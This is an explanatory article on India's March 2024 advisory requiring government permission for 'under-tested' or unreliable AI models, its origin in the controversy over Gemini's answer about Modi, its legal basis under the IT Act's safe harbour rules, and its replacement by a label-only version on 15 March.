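# India's March 2024 advisory on "under-tested" AI and its withdrawal

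## The law on online platforms and the chatbot answer that prompted the advisory

On 1 March 2024 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent online platforms a letter about their legal duties, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). It told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing / unreliable" artificial intelligence to users in India. Two weeks later, after criticism from start-ups and lawyers, the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and kept most of the rest. A week before the first letter, a minister had accused Google of breaking Indian law over its chatbot Gemini's answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist.

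*India's foray into regulating AI*, a summary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, explains that MeitY makes India's internet policy. Ashwini Vaishnaw headed the ministry at the time, and Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the minister of state under him, did most of the public talking. The March letter was an "advisory", meaning it told companies how to comply with existing law and was not itself a statute or formal rule.

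### Safe harbour and how a platform loses it

The Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act) governs electronic records and online services. Its central term is "intermediary". According to *Analysis* (Tripathy, 2024), a lawyer's commentary on the advisories, the term covers anyone who receives, stores or transmits electronic records for another person, or provides a service concerning those records. Intermediaries include telecom companies, search engines, online marketplaces and cyber cafes.

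Parliament amended the Act in 2008 to protect intermediaries from liability for what other people put on their services, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. This protection, known as "safe harbour", is in section 79, which the legal database Indian Kanoon reproduces in *Section 79 in The Information Technology Act, 2000* (2000). The protection covers only "third party information". The intermediary must either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or refrain from starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or modifying its contents. It must also observe "due diligence". It loses the protection if it helps commit the unlawful act, or if it learns of unlawful material, from the government or otherwise, and does not remove it quickly.

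Rules made under the Act set out what counts as due diligence. The current rules, which replaced a 2011 set, are *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021*, or the IT Rules. Rule 3(1)(b), which Chandrasekhar cited against Google, requires every intermediary to make "reasonable efforts" to keep eleven kinds of content off its service. They include obscene material, content harmful to children, copyright infringements, misinformation, impersonation, threats to the unity of India or to public order, computer viruses and certain online games. The eleventh is anything that violates any law in force. Social media companies with more than five million registered users in India are "significant social media intermediaries" and have further duties, such as appointing a compliance officer who lives in India.

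If someone uploads a doctored video of a neighbour to a video site and the neighbour complains, the rules give the site 24 hours to take reasonable steps to remove it. If the site does so, it keeps its safe harbour and only the uploader has to answer for the video. If it ignores the complaint, Rule 7 applies. Under that rule, as reproduced in itlaw.in's *IT Rules 2021* (2021), an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses the protection of section 79(1) and becomes liable under any law that applies. Someone still has to show that the video broke a law and that the site shares the blame. But a company that carries millions of posts a day does not want to argue this for each post, so the threat of losing safe harbour gives the ministry a good deal of leverage even if it prosecutes no one.

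The government had recently expanded platforms' duty over forbidden content. Until October 2022, a platform only had to tell its users what they must not post. An amendment that month required platforms to make reasonable efforts to stop users from posting forbidden content, and removed "defamatory" and "libellous" from the list of what was forbidden. Another amendment, in April 2023, added the words "by itself", which extended the duty to content the platform itself hosts or publishes.

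### A government that did not plan to regulate AI

None of these rules was about AI, and in early 2023 the government had no plans to change that. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* reports that Sridhar Vembu, head of the software company Zoho, urged the government to regulate AI immediately, and that a few days later, on 5 April, a member of parliament asked Vaishnaw whether it would. Vaishnaw acknowledged ethical concerns and risks in his written reply, but said the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence", as quoted in Deccan Herald's *Govt not considering to regulate AI growth*.

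The government softened its position within six weeks of the April 2023 answer. On 16 May it said it was considering a framework for platforms such as ChatGPT that would cover algorithmic bias and copyright and that India would draft with like-minded countries, according to the Times of India's *India for international framework to regulate AI platforms like ChatGPT* (2023). Critics of the March 2024 advisory could fairly cite the April answer against the ministry, but not as its final position in 2023. Both statements were still far from proposing a permit for individual models.

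In practice, the ministry treated AI as a content problem and wrote to platforms whenever a piece of content caused alarm. In early November 2023, a video spread that appeared to show the actress Rashmika Mandanna entering a lift. Someone had used AI to put her face on footage of a British influencer of Indian origin. The ministry issued an advisory on 7 November, one day after the video went viral, as Daily Excelsior's *Govt issues advisory to social media platforms over deepfakes* reported. It told significant social media intermediaries to identify misinformation and deepfakes, remove such content within 36 hours of a report, and act within 24 hours on complaints about impersonation. It also reminded them of Rule 7. Chandrasekhar described it as the second such advisory in six months, according to PTI's *Govt Asks Social Media Firms to Identify, Remove Misinformation, Deepfakes* (2023).

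Chandrasekhar also said that the 36-hour limit applied to reports from users as well as from the authorities. The ministry's rules set that limit for court orders and government notices, and allow 72 hours for most user complaints. The discrepancy did little harm, since nobody was going to defend removing deepfakes slowly, but it shows how freely the ministry paraphrased its rules when it spoke about them or wrote to platforms.

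The second deepfake advisory followed a public warning by Modi on 17 November about the dangers of deepfakes. Chandrasekhar then held two meetings with the industry, which the ministry called Digital India Dialogues. On 26 December the ministry sent all intermediaries an advisory with the procedures that, by its account, both sides had agreed. Platforms were to tell users at registration, at every login and at every upload what Rule 3(1)(b) forbids, according to the ministry's press release, which FinTech BizNews reprinted as *Comply With IT Rules, Intermediaries Advised* (2023). Some commentary, including the law firm JSA's note *MeitY's advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024), dates this advisory to 23 December, but the March letter and the ministry's answer to parliament both give 26 December.

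That answer, *Action Against Deepfakes* (2024), dates from 7 February and is the best statement of the ministry's thinking just before the Gemini affair. Chandrasekhar, who signed it, called deepfakes "misinformation powered by AI". The existing rules already covered them because Rule 3(1)(b) forbade misinformation and impersonation, and a platform that failed to follow the December advisory would automatically lose safe harbour. Vaishnaw had announced in November that the government would write regulations specifically for deepfakes, but JURIST's *India government issues advisory to combat deepfakes on social media platforms* (2023) noted that no draft had appeared by the time of the December advisory.

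The approach makes sense for deepfakes, where a user makes a fake video, a platform carries it, and the rules require the platform to take it down. With a chatbot, the company's own system composes the text rather than a user, so it is an open question whether the company is an intermediary.

### "Is Modi a fascist?"

Chandrasekhar had left that question unaddressed once before. In November 2023, a user posted an image of Google's Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, describing the pro-government website OpIndia as biased and unreliable. He responded that bias in AI platforms violated the 2021 rules and that users could file complaints about it, according to Scroll.in's *What do a minister's threats against Google's chatbot mean for AI*.

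It happened again on a larger scale three months later, on Friday 23 February 2024, when screenshots of Gemini's answers to one question about three politicians spread on X. Mukherji's *Google AI's answer on whether Modi is 'fascist' sparks outrage in India* traces the uproar to a viral post by the journalist Arnab Ray. Asked whether Modi was a fascist, Gemini had replied that he had been "accused of implementing policies that some experts have characterised as fascist". The full reply, in Storyboard18's *MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar reacts to Gemini AI's response to query*, also gave grounds for the accusation: the Hindu nationalist ideology of his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a crackdown on dissent, and violence against religious minorities.

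The other two answers were far more guarded. Gemini called the question about Volodymyr Zelenskyy, the president of Ukraine, "complex and highly contested". When asked about Donald Trump, then a former president running for office again, it remarked on elections and fast-changing information and suggested trying Google Search. One later account names Xi Jinping instead of Zelenskyy, but the reports from the time agree on Zelenskyy. The Trump reply looks like a stock response triggered by a filter for election topics, and the simplest explanation of the contrast is that the filter caught Trump's name but missed Modi's. Modi's supporters saw a double standard. A journalist associated with the news site Firstpost called Gemini "downright malicious" and asked the government to take note.

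Chandrasekhar replied to that post the same day and wrote that the answers were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" and also broke "several provisions of the Criminal code", according to Scroll.in's *'IT Act violation', says Union minister on Google AI tool's reply* (2024). He did not say which of the eleven kinds of content he meant, or which provisions of the code.

It is hard to tell which provision the minister had in mind. Prateek Waghre, who then headed the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, told Scroll.in that the IT Rules contain nothing about bias. They mention it only once, in Rule 4(4), which requires large social networks to review their automated moderation tools for bias and has no bearing on a chatbot's opinions. Defamation would be a more natural complaint. Storyboard18 printed a version of Rule 3(1)(b) that included the word "defamatory", but the October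 2022 amendment had removed it. The rule still had a catch-all clause about violating any law, but to use it the minister would have needed to name the law.

Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* proposes a different reading that connects the minister's citation to the April 2023 amendment. The amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep off their services anything about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as false. This provision cannot have been the ground on 23 February because, by Tripathy's account, the government did not designate the unit until 20 March. Chambers and Partners' *Investing in AI in India (Part 3)* records that the Bombay High Court struck the provision down that September.

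Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer at the firm Trilegal, raised a more basic objection. He told Scroll.in that Rule 3(1)(b) deals with third-party information, and that a chatbot that has learned from millions of opinions about the prime minister is not passing on any particular one. On his view, the rule does not apply to the chatbot's answers. The ministry could have pointed to the words "by itself" in the amended rule, which seem to cover a platform's own output. But the rule binds only intermediaries, and Waghre said there was no consensus on whether Google counts as one when Gemini composes an answer. If Gemini's answers are not third-party information, however, Section 79's safe harbour does not protect them either, and Google would have to defend each answer under ordinary law.

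Pranesh Prakash, a technology policy expert, also raised a technical objection. He pointed out that language models are not deterministic and can give opposite answers to the same question a minute apart. A screenshot therefore records only one of a range of possible answers and is weak evidence of a fixed political position. This variability may not excuse the maker, though Google's own response came close to saying that it did.

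### The word "unreliable"

On Saturday 24 February Google said that it had worked quickly to address the issue. Its spokesperson described Gemini as a tool for creativity and productivity that "may not always be reliable", especially on current events, political topics and evolving news. Chandrasekhar replied on X that platforms had a legal obligation to ensure safety and trust, and that "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law", Kalra and Vengattil reported for Reuters. He added that India's digital citizens were "not to be experimented on" with unreliable platforms, algorithms and models, according to The Tribune's *AI tool 'not reliable': Google; no exemption under law, says Centre*.

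It is unclear whether Google apologised. Its public statement contained no apology. After the March advisory, Chandrasekhar told the Times of India that Google had apologised in its reply to a government notice and had admitted that the platform was unreliable. The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* reported this as fact, but its only source is the minister. Google was contrite in those weeks about a separate problem, Gemini's inaccurate pictures of historical people. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company Alphabet, called the tool's biases "unacceptable".

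All this took place weeks before a general election in which almost a billion people could vote, in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June. Observers expected the BJP to win a clear majority. The government had reason to worry about fabricated videos, although the Reuters Institute describes how the parties themselves were using AI to make personalised messages from candidates and lifelike clips of dead leaders. A chatbot's opinion of the prime minister was more awkward then than it would have been a year earlier. The Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) described the March letter as part of a wider increase in scrutiny of foreign technology companies before the vote.

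The letter went out on Friday 1 March, seven days after Chandrasekhar's first post. Neither Google nor Gemini appears in it. The ministry presented it as a continuation of the December advisory and gave only one reason, that platforms were failing in their due diligence. Gemini's role in prompting the permission requirement is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one. In defending Gemini, Google had itself more or less called it unreliable. The minister used the word against the company the same day and complained about experimenting on citizens. A week later, the advisory required the government's permission for "under-testing / unreliable" AI.

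The deepfake campaign and the election could have led to an advisory even without Gemini, and they probably explain the parts of the letter on synthetic media and the electoral process. They do not explain the category of "under-tested" or unreliable AI. Unreliability is a complaint about chatbots, whereas a more reliable deepfake tool is a bigger problem because it makes more convincing fakes.

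## What the two advisories asked for, and what "under-tested" could mean

### The letter of 1 March

The 1 March advisory was two pages long and mostly restated duties that platforms already had. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology used it to add four instructions to those it had given in December.

The first requirement was that companies ensure the AI on their services did not let users post or share anything forbidden by Rule 3(1)(b), or break the IT Act in any other way. This is stricter than the rule, which requires "reasonable efforts". It is also hard to apply to chatbots. IPRMENTLAW (2024), a legal blog, asked whether a user who types an unlawful prompt has thereby uploaded unlawful content. If so, the company would be answerable for words it cannot control.

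Companies also had to keep their services free of "any bias or discrimination" and of threats to the integrity of elections. The law firm AZB & Partners notes in *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) that Rule 3(1)(b) mentions neither. The ministry was therefore adding a duty, but it did not explain what counts as bias. Tripathy doubted that anyone could comply fully, because gendered nouns in many Indian languages can produce gendered answers where a user expects neutral ones, and some biases appear only once people use a system in a particular setting. IPRMENTLAW wondered whether a true statement about a politician could threaten an election.

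The third instruction, the permission clause, required the government's explicit permission to use "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, "software(s) or algorithm(s)", or to make them available on the "Indian Internet". The company also had to label the "possible and inherent fallibility or unreliability" of the output, and could do so with a "consent popup". JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models* (2024) found the term odd, because a consent popup normally obtains a user's agreement and this one would only give a warning.

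The last of the four instructions was for companies to explain in their terms of service the consequences for users who deal in unlawful material, which were removal of the content, loss of the account and punishment under the law. Rule 3(1)(c) already required much the same.

A separate paragraph covered software that lets people create or alter text, audio or video that someone could use as misinformation or a deepfake. It said the company should label the result or embed a permanent unique identifier in it, to help trace the tool, its user and the "creator or first originator" of the fake. Including text makes this very broad, since almost any paragraph from a chatbot could serve as misinformation. Hindustan Times' *Under-testing AI models must get govt permission before deployment* noted that the ministry did not define "deepfake". The ministry also did not choose a technical standard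 for the labels, and AZB & Partners add that watermarks are easy to remove.

The letter ended with a threat of prosecution under the IT Act and "several other statues [sic] of the criminal code". The ministry told companies to comply immediately and to submit an "Action Taken-cum-Status Report" within 15 days, by 16 March.

### What the ministry changed on 15 March

The replacement came out on the evening before that deadline. According to the news agency report in LatestLY (2024), the ministry issued it "in suppression of" the first advisory, presumably meaning "in supersession of".

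| Subject | 1 March | 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful content | Rule 3(1)(b) and the IT Act | Rule 3(1)(b), the IT Act and all other laws in force |
| Bias and elections | No bias, discrimination or threat to the electoral process | Same duty, slightly reworded |
| Under-tested or unreliable AI | Government permission and a label | A label only, which "further development on such models" also needs |
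| Warning about errors | May use a "consent popup" | Popup or an equivalent |
| Terms of service | Must explain the consequences of unlawful content | Same |
| Synthetic content | Label or permanent identifier; tracing extends to the "first originator" | Label or permanent identifier; tracing extends to whoever changes the content |
| Penalties | Possible prosecution of companies and users | Same in substance |
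| Timing | Immediate compliance, report within 15 days | Immediate compliance, no report |

Companies no longer had to seek permission or report. The other changes were smaller than some summaries suggest. Saraf and Partners, a law firm, lists the reference to other laws among the significant changes, but the eleventh item of Rule 3(1)(b) already covered anything that violates any law in force. IAPP and datenschutz notizen (2024), a German data protection blog, both describe users' exposure to prosecution as new, although the 1 March letter had already threatened users "when identified".

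Summaries also disagree about the "first originator". Lexplosion's *MEITY publishes revised Advisory on deployment of AI models by intermediaries* lists the originator among those the revised label must identify. JSA believes the ministry kept the requirement and extended it to people who later alter the content. Khan (2024), in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent*, quotes a long passage containing the phrase, but Myind's *Indian government withdraws advisory mandating approval for new AI products* (2024) reports that the phrase was removed.

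Myind is almost certainly right. Khan's passage matches the 1 March letter word for word, and Lexplosion's list follows that earlier wording. Myind quotes a sentence that was not in the first letter, requiring metadata that can identify the "user or computer resource that has effected such change". LatestLY and AZB & Partners describe the revised clause the same way, and neither mentions an originator.

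Hindustan Times explained that the phrase referred to the source of synthetic content, not to the first sender of a forwarded WhatsApp message. Even so, the new wording requires less. Read literally, it requires an image generator to mark a fake as its own product but not to record who typed the prompt. If somebody then edits the fake, the metadata should identify that person or the computer resource that made the change. This is a strange way to find the culprit, and it works only if the editing software preserves and updates another company's metadata. Labels and permanent metadata became binding only with the 2026 rules, which the law firm Hogan Lovells summarises.

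### Words without definitions

The permission clause depended on four terms: "under-testing", "unreliable", "platform" and "Indian Internet". Neither the two advisories nor the IT Act and IT Rules define any of them.

"Under-testing" could mean that a model is still undergoing tests. Achiverai's *MeitY approval must for companies to roll out AI, generative AI models* reproduces a press report that took it this way and applied the clause to models that were being tested, in beta or "unreliable in any form". The term could also mean that a model has had too little testing. The ministry's change to "Under-tested" in the second advisory, which Deccan Herald (2024) quotes, favours this reading. Chandrasekhar spoke of "untested" platforms when he explained the first letter on X.

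Who needs permission depends on which reading is chosen. If the clause covers models still undergoing tests, a developer needs permission if it keeps testing after release but not if it stops. If it covers models with too little testing, somebody has to decide how much is enough, and Tripathy found no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory in India that could settle it. If it covers only untested models, it applies to hardly any product from a large company, and certainly not to Gemini.

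"Unreliable" is even harder to interpret. Every language model sometimes produces false statements, and IPRMENTLAW concluded that since no company could guarantee accurate output, the clause seemed to apply to all AI. The ministry's wording supports this, because it called the fallibility of the output "inherent". On that reading, every chatbot in India needed a permit, and so did the spam filters and recommendation systems that fall under "software(s) or algorithm(s)", since they also make mistakes.

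Alternatively, "unreliable" could have meant less reliable than some acceptable level. That is a sensible reading, but someone has to set the level and say what it measures. A model may summarise documents well but handle last week's news badly, and an error rate that is harmless in film recommendations could be dangerous in medical advice. The ministry did not specify an error rate, a set of test questions or a list of uses.

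One reading needs no official threshold. *India Warns Devs — No Unreliable AI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, took the clause to cover models that "their developers consider unreliable or still in testing". A company can apply that test to itself, but it puts the burden on developers who are candid about their products and exempts those who claim that theirs work perfectly. The reading is also circular, because the clause required a label admitting fallibility, and any company that attached one would be giving evidence that it needed permission.

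The other two terms, "platform" and "Indian Internet", determine who had to comply and where. Tripathy points out that an online shop selling its own stock is a platform in ordinary speech but not an intermediary in law. She expects "platform" to mean, in practice, intermediaries other than social media, such as search engines and marketplaces, and thinks a court challenge is possible if the ministry meant more. The "Indian Internet" might mean services hosted in India, services aimed at Indians, or everything that a person in India can open, which is most of the web. The second advisory replaced it with "users in India", one of the few changes that made the ministry's wording clearer.

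### Four cases

Google had said that Gemini "may not always be reliable", so the clause would cover it by Google's own account. It would also cover ChatGPT, whose page carried a notice about mistakes. Gemini stood out because of its answer about Modi, but that answer is a poor example of unreliability in the sense of inaccuracy, because it reported an accusation that critics had in fact made. The minister complained of bias, which the advisory dealt with in a different clause.

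Gemini was also already on the market. The ministry had written of "use" and "availability" and demanded immediate compliance, although press reports described the clause as a condition for launching new models. Read literally, the clause required Google to switch Gemini off in India on 1 March and wait for an answer. The ministry made no provision for existing products and did not say whether each update would need a new permit.

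Krutrim, a chatbot from the Indian company Ola, came out shortly before the advisory. According to the Internet Governance Project, its answers were full of inaccuracies and fabricated information, yet it attracted much less attention than Gemini. If "unreliable" refers to factual errors, Krutrim needed permission at least as much as Gemini did. According to Singh in *AI revolution*, the ministry did not address even the revised advisory to Krutrim.

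Hindustan Times asked Krutrim whether Modi was a fascist, and the chatbot replied that its knowledge of the topic was limited. It gave detailed answers to similar questions about Xi Jinping and Adolf Hitler. It also said that Indira Gandhi, a former prime minister from the rival Congress party, was "not a fascist in the traditional sense", although she had established a "constitutional dictatorship". Gemini had offended Modi's supporters by doing the reverse, answering more fully about Modi than about other leaders. A few questions are weak evidence of how either chatbot behaves in general. But if uneven treatment of politicians is bias, both chatbots showed it, and the ministry would have needed another reason to act against only one of them.

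Suppose a start-up builds a tutoring app on an OpenAI model. The 1 March text does not settle whether OpenAI or the start-up should apply, or whether a permit for the model would cover the app. There are reasons to examine both the model and the app, since the model's errors carry over into the app and the start-up's instructions and extra training can change how the model behaves. Chandrasekhar soon said that start-ups were exempt, though the letter made no such exception. The second advisory partly settles the question for labels, since its phrase "further development on such models" seems to cover products that adapt someone else's model. Tripathy also expected the duties to spread through contracts, with intermediaries asking the developers of outside models for warranties, audits and compensation for losses, even where those developers are not intermediaries and the rules do not bind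 them.

The last case is a model that anyone can download and run on a laptop. The ministry had written to intermediaries and platforms, and a model is neither, as Myind observes of the revised advisory. Once someone has downloaded the model, there may be no service left to regulate. The nearest intermediary is the website that hosts the file for its developer. If that site needed permission for each unreliable model it made available in India, it would have to assess thousands of files made by other people. If it didn't need permission, a company could avoid the clause by publishing its model for users to run themselves. Nothing in the advisory suggests that the ministry had considered this.

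### What a permit would have needed

Permission means a company may not offer a product until an official agrees. With notification, the company informs the government and can go ahead. Tripathy mentions the American executive order of October 2023, which required AI developers to disclose safety test results to the government but did not set up a licensing regime. A published testing standard lets a company check its own product and know before launch whether it passes. Labelling leaves the product on the market and warns the user. The 1 March advisory combined permission with labelling, and the second advisory kept only the labelling.

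This is why the ministry could leave "unreliable" undefined in the second advisory with much less harm. A cautious company can put a warning on everything it offers without deciding which products are unreliable. JSA still complained that nobody knew which models needed the label or what form it should take, and IPRMENTLAW could not tell whether ChatGPT's existing notice was sufficient. But a wrong guess about a label is easy to correct, while a wrong guess about permission could lead to prosecution or keep a lawful product off the market.

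For a permission requirement to work, a company needs to know what test its product must pass and who will assess it. It also needs a way to appeal a refusal and a deadline for the decision, since without a deadline the government can block a product by never replying. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology provided none of these, nor an application form or a list of documents to submit. The closest the letter came to a procedure was giving a telephone number and email address for its signatory, an official in the ministry's cyber law group.

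The ministry demanded compliance with immediate effect, so companies needed the procedure on the day the letter arrived. Without that demand, the details could have followed later, since a two-page letter would not normally contain a full licensing system.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover points that the ministry had left out. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exempt research and internal use. They define generative AI and its providers, put the Cyberspace Administration and other named bodies in charge, and require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services that can influence public opinion. That last category is also open to interpretation, and the measures are far more intrusive than the Indian letter, since they require providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values". But the filing requirement depends on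 a service's public influence, not its reliability, so a Chinese company did not have to judge whether its model made too many mistakes to know whether it had to file.

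## Whether the ministry could require permission, and how it came to retreat

### The case against the clause

Critics argued that the ministry had no legal authority to require permission, a problem it could not have fixed with a second letter, as it could the missing form and deadline. Apar Gupta, a lawyer who co-founded the Internet Freedom Foundation, was among these critics, and Amber Sinha set out the objection in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory* (2024), five days after the advisory.

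The argument begins with the principle that a ministry may impose a duty on companies only if a statute, or a rule made under one, allows it. Sinha notes that an advisory has no statutory force and only informs the public of existing law. JSA agrees and refers to a "plethora" of Indian judgments holding that advisories are not binding, but names none.

The argument also depends on the premise that neither the IT Act nor the IT Rules provides for licensing AI models. Tripathy found no provision that does, and thought the permission clause was arguably an overreach for that reason. The closest provisions do not supply this power. Section 87 of the Act, on which the IT Rules are based, lets the central government make rules and issue guidelines to intermediaries. But the government makes rules by notifying them in the official gazette, and it had not published this letter at all. Rule 13 of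 the IT Rules mentions guidance and advisories for publishers, but JSA found it unclear whether the ministry could issue advisories on AI governance under the rules.

Finally, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology did not say what power it was using. TechCrunch's *India reverses AI stance, requires government approval for model launches* reported that the ministry had cited its powers under the Act and the Rules. The ministry's letter did name both, but as the source of the companies' duties, and it cited no section that lets the ministry demand permission. This omission matters less than the previous premise, because if the Act had contained a licensing power, failing to cite it might have been only a drafting mistake. Critics could find no such power anywhere, so they concluded that the permission clause had no legal force.

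On 30 March 2026 the ministry proposed a new Rule 3(4), which would require intermediaries to obey its written advisories as part of their due diligence or risk losing safe harbour. According to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026), no rule had previously linked advisories to safe harbour, and platforms could contest them or delay acting on them. The ministry described the amendments as "clarificatory", so it can still argue that obeying advisories was always part of due diligence. But the draft also requires every such direction to specify its legal basis and to be consistent with the Act. The 1 March letter would have failed the first requirement and, if Sinha and Tripathy are right, the second as well. In August 2026 an official told Hindustan Times that the ministry might bring this rule into force separately from the rest of the package (*MeitY set to notify portion of IT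 Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026).

Gupta added that companies comply with such letters anyway. A legal commentary on Mondaq likewise says that platforms followed earlier advisories to manage risk, not because any provision made compliance a condition of safe harbour. AZB & Partners concluded that the revised advisory was not binding, but told readers that its contents remained "of interest for all intermediaries". Tripathy also advised all intermediaries to heed it, because a company that ignored it might breach the underlying rules, which are binding. To challenge an advisory in court, a platform would have to sue the ministry that writes the rules on which its safe harbour depends. Few companies would do that over a letter they can satisfy with a warning label, although more might have sued over a demand to hold back a product.

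### What the ministers said in reply

Neither minister claimed a licensing power. TechCrunch reported that Chandrasekhar said the letter was "signalling that this is the future of regulation" and that the ministry was "doing it as an advisory today". According to NewsDrum's *Not good for society to make untested AI model public*, Vaishnaw said on 4 March that the letter was not binding and only made firms aware that they should test their models before release. In the same report, he said that no untested model could be made public.

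The letter's wording partly supports them. The ministry "advised" companies and "requested" compliance. It threatened prosecution for breaches of the IT Act and the IT Rules, not, strictly speaking, for launching a model without permission. But the permission clause uses the word "must", and it is unusual for advice to come with a 15-day deadline for reporting on action taken.

If the letter was only advice, most of the legal objection no longer applies, since a ministry needs no special power to give advice. But then companies were free to launch without permission, and the ministry was inviting large platforms to consult it first, which it could have stated in the letter.

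Chandrasekhar also argued that permission would protect the companies. He wrote on X on 4 March that platforms already had obligations under the IT Act and criminal law, and that consumers could sue them. Seeking permission, labelling the product and getting users' consent was therefore an "insurance policy". In a second post that day, quoted by Inc42, he advised major platforms to "take permission from govt before you deploy error prone platforms". There is some sense in this. A company can more easily show that it took care if it told the authorities about its model's weaknesses, warned its users and waited for an answer before releasing it.

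Sinha replied that no legal provision seemed to let the government offer extra protection to platforms that were supposedly breaking the law. A permit from the ministry is not among the conditions for safe harbour in Section 79, and it would not stop a user from suing. Hindustan Times' *AI advisory is only for significant platforms, says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar* raised the question of whether users could then sue the government as well, since it would have approved the model that harmed them.

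Sinha also asked why the ministry would deny this insurance to startups, which Chandrasekhar had just exempted. This objection is weaker, because he may have meant that startups could apply but did not have to. It still exposes an inconsistency, because Chandrasekhar offered the exemption as a relief, which makes sense only if permission is a burden.

Vaishnaw defended the letter by saying that the safety of citizens and of the democratic process required it, and that companies had released models without thorough testing and apologised afterwards, according to ANI's *Ministry brought advisory on AI in interest of citizens' safety* (2024). These reasons may justify regulating AI, but they do not give a ministry the power to do so by letter. The ministry also knew of another route. According to AZB & Partners, it had indicated in press reports from January 2024 that it might amend Rule 3(1)(b)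 to cover AI models if the Digital India Act, the planned successor to the IT Act, took too long.

### Whether safe harbour covers a chatbot's own words

The insurance argument holds only if an AI company has a safe harbour to lose. Section 79 protects intermediaries from liability for third-party information, but a chatbot composes its own answers. Hindustan Times noted in March 2024 that those answers depend on both the user's prompt and the training data, and said it was unclear whether the law protected them. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), a paper by Mohanty and Sahu for the think tank Carnegie India, cites an interview with a lawyer who said the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI. Generative AI may be neither an intermediary nor a publisher under the Act.

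A permit would not add to a company's legal immunity for its chatbot's answers. If the company is an intermediary and the answers count as third-party information, it keeps its immunity by meeting the conditions in section 79, with or without a permit. If the answers are the company's own, it has no immunity for them, and the ministry cannot grant it by letter. At most, the permit would be evidence that the company had taken care, which a judge could disregard.

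More than two years later, a member of the lower house of Parliament asked the government whether generative AI systems, including chatbots, are intermediaries, and whether it would issue guidelines distinguishing systems that give access to other people's content from those that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, by then a minister of state for electronics and information technology, replied in writing on 29 July 2026. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), he said that whether a system is an intermediary and qualifies for safe harbour depends on the "nature of the service provided", the functions it performs and the applicable law.

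This is a defensible reading of a statute that defines intermediaries by what they do. It suggests that a tool that fetches web pages has a better claim to protection than one that writes essays, and that a product that does both might be protected for only part of its output. But Prasada did not say which functions count, so a company with a chatbot in India cannot tell from his answer whether it is protected. In 2024 the ministry had told such companies to comply with an intermediary's duties without first establishing that they were intermediaries.

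Officials have since begun to consider narrowing the protection. In November 2026, a senior official told Business Standard that a platform whose algorithms rank or promote users' posts has "an active role" in what happens to them and should not have blanket immunity (*Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms*, 2026). The talks are at an early stage, and the sources accepted that the change would require amending the IT Act. The proposal concerns social media, but if ranking other people's posts is too active a role for immunity, it is hard to see how an AI model that writes the text itself could qualify.

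### Founders, investors and policy experts

In the letter's first days, founders worried about whether they could still release their products, and most critics did not argue about section 79. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India". Pratik Desai, the founder of KissanAI, was working from San Francisco on AI for Indian farmers and training a low-cost model to deal with pests and crop diseases. After four years of full-time work, he called the letter "terrible and demotivating" and wrote that he had been a fool to think he could bring generative AI to Indian agriculture. Deccan Herald reported that one X user called the requirement India's "AI Salt Tax", presumably after the colonial tax that Gandhi marched against in 1930.

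Several startups also argued that only giant corporations could afford the testing and approvals, so the letter would let those corporations dominate the market. This was the founders' most substantial point, since the fixed cost of a permit is harder on a company of ten people than on Google. But it applies only if startups need the permit. If the ministry had firmly exempted them, the clause would have burdened their largest competitors instead.

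Martin Casado, a partner at the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote "What a travesty". TechCrunch found that Indian venture capitalists were also alarmed and feared such rules would hold the country back in a race where it was already behind. Founders and investors stood to lose money, and many were reacting to press reports of a letter that the ministry had not published. Their posts are therefore weak evidence of what the permit would have cost, though they are good evidence of how badly the industry took the letter.

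The policy experts were more concerned with how a permit system would work. Rohit Kumar, of the public policy firm The Quantum Hub, raised concerns about how quickly products could reach the market. A company that must wait for approval loses time at every launch, and perhaps at every update, a serious problem for products that change every few months. Meghna Bal, of the technology policy think tank Esya Centre, objected to licensing. Deccan Herald reported doubts about who would approve the models and whether any approval system could keep up with the technology.

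Opinion outside the industry was less uniform than the first weekend suggested. Mohanty and Sahu found later in 2024 that most of the civil society representatives they spoke to, like the companies, opposed a comprehensive AI law for now. But one scholar called the claim that regulation stifles innovation a "convenient oversimplification" that benefits incumbents. The startups had said that regulation would benefit incumbents. Both can be true, since a large company may prefer no rules but still cope with a permit requirement better than its smaller rivals.

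### From the first letter to the second

Reporters soon obtained copies of the letter, and criticism, including from Indian startups, built up over the weekend of 2 and 3 March. Vaishnaw was also occupied that weekend with a dispute between Indian startups and Google. According to The Wire (2024), Google had removed apps by ten Indian developers from its app store because they had not paid its fees, and Vaishnaw said on the Saturday that he had told the company to support India's startups and had spoken to it several times that day.

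On Monday 4 March, Chandrasekhar posted two clarifications on X, from what IAPP describes as a personal account. In the first, he wrote that the advisory was aimed at "significant platforms", that only large platforms needed permission, and that the requirement would "not apply to startups". In the second, he advised major platforms to seek permission and blamed "noise and confusion" on people who should know better, adding a shrugging emoji. Sinha thought Chandrasekhar sounded annoyed, and found the government far less contrite than in 2015, when it withdrew a draft encryption policy within a month and blamed a junior officer for the drafting.

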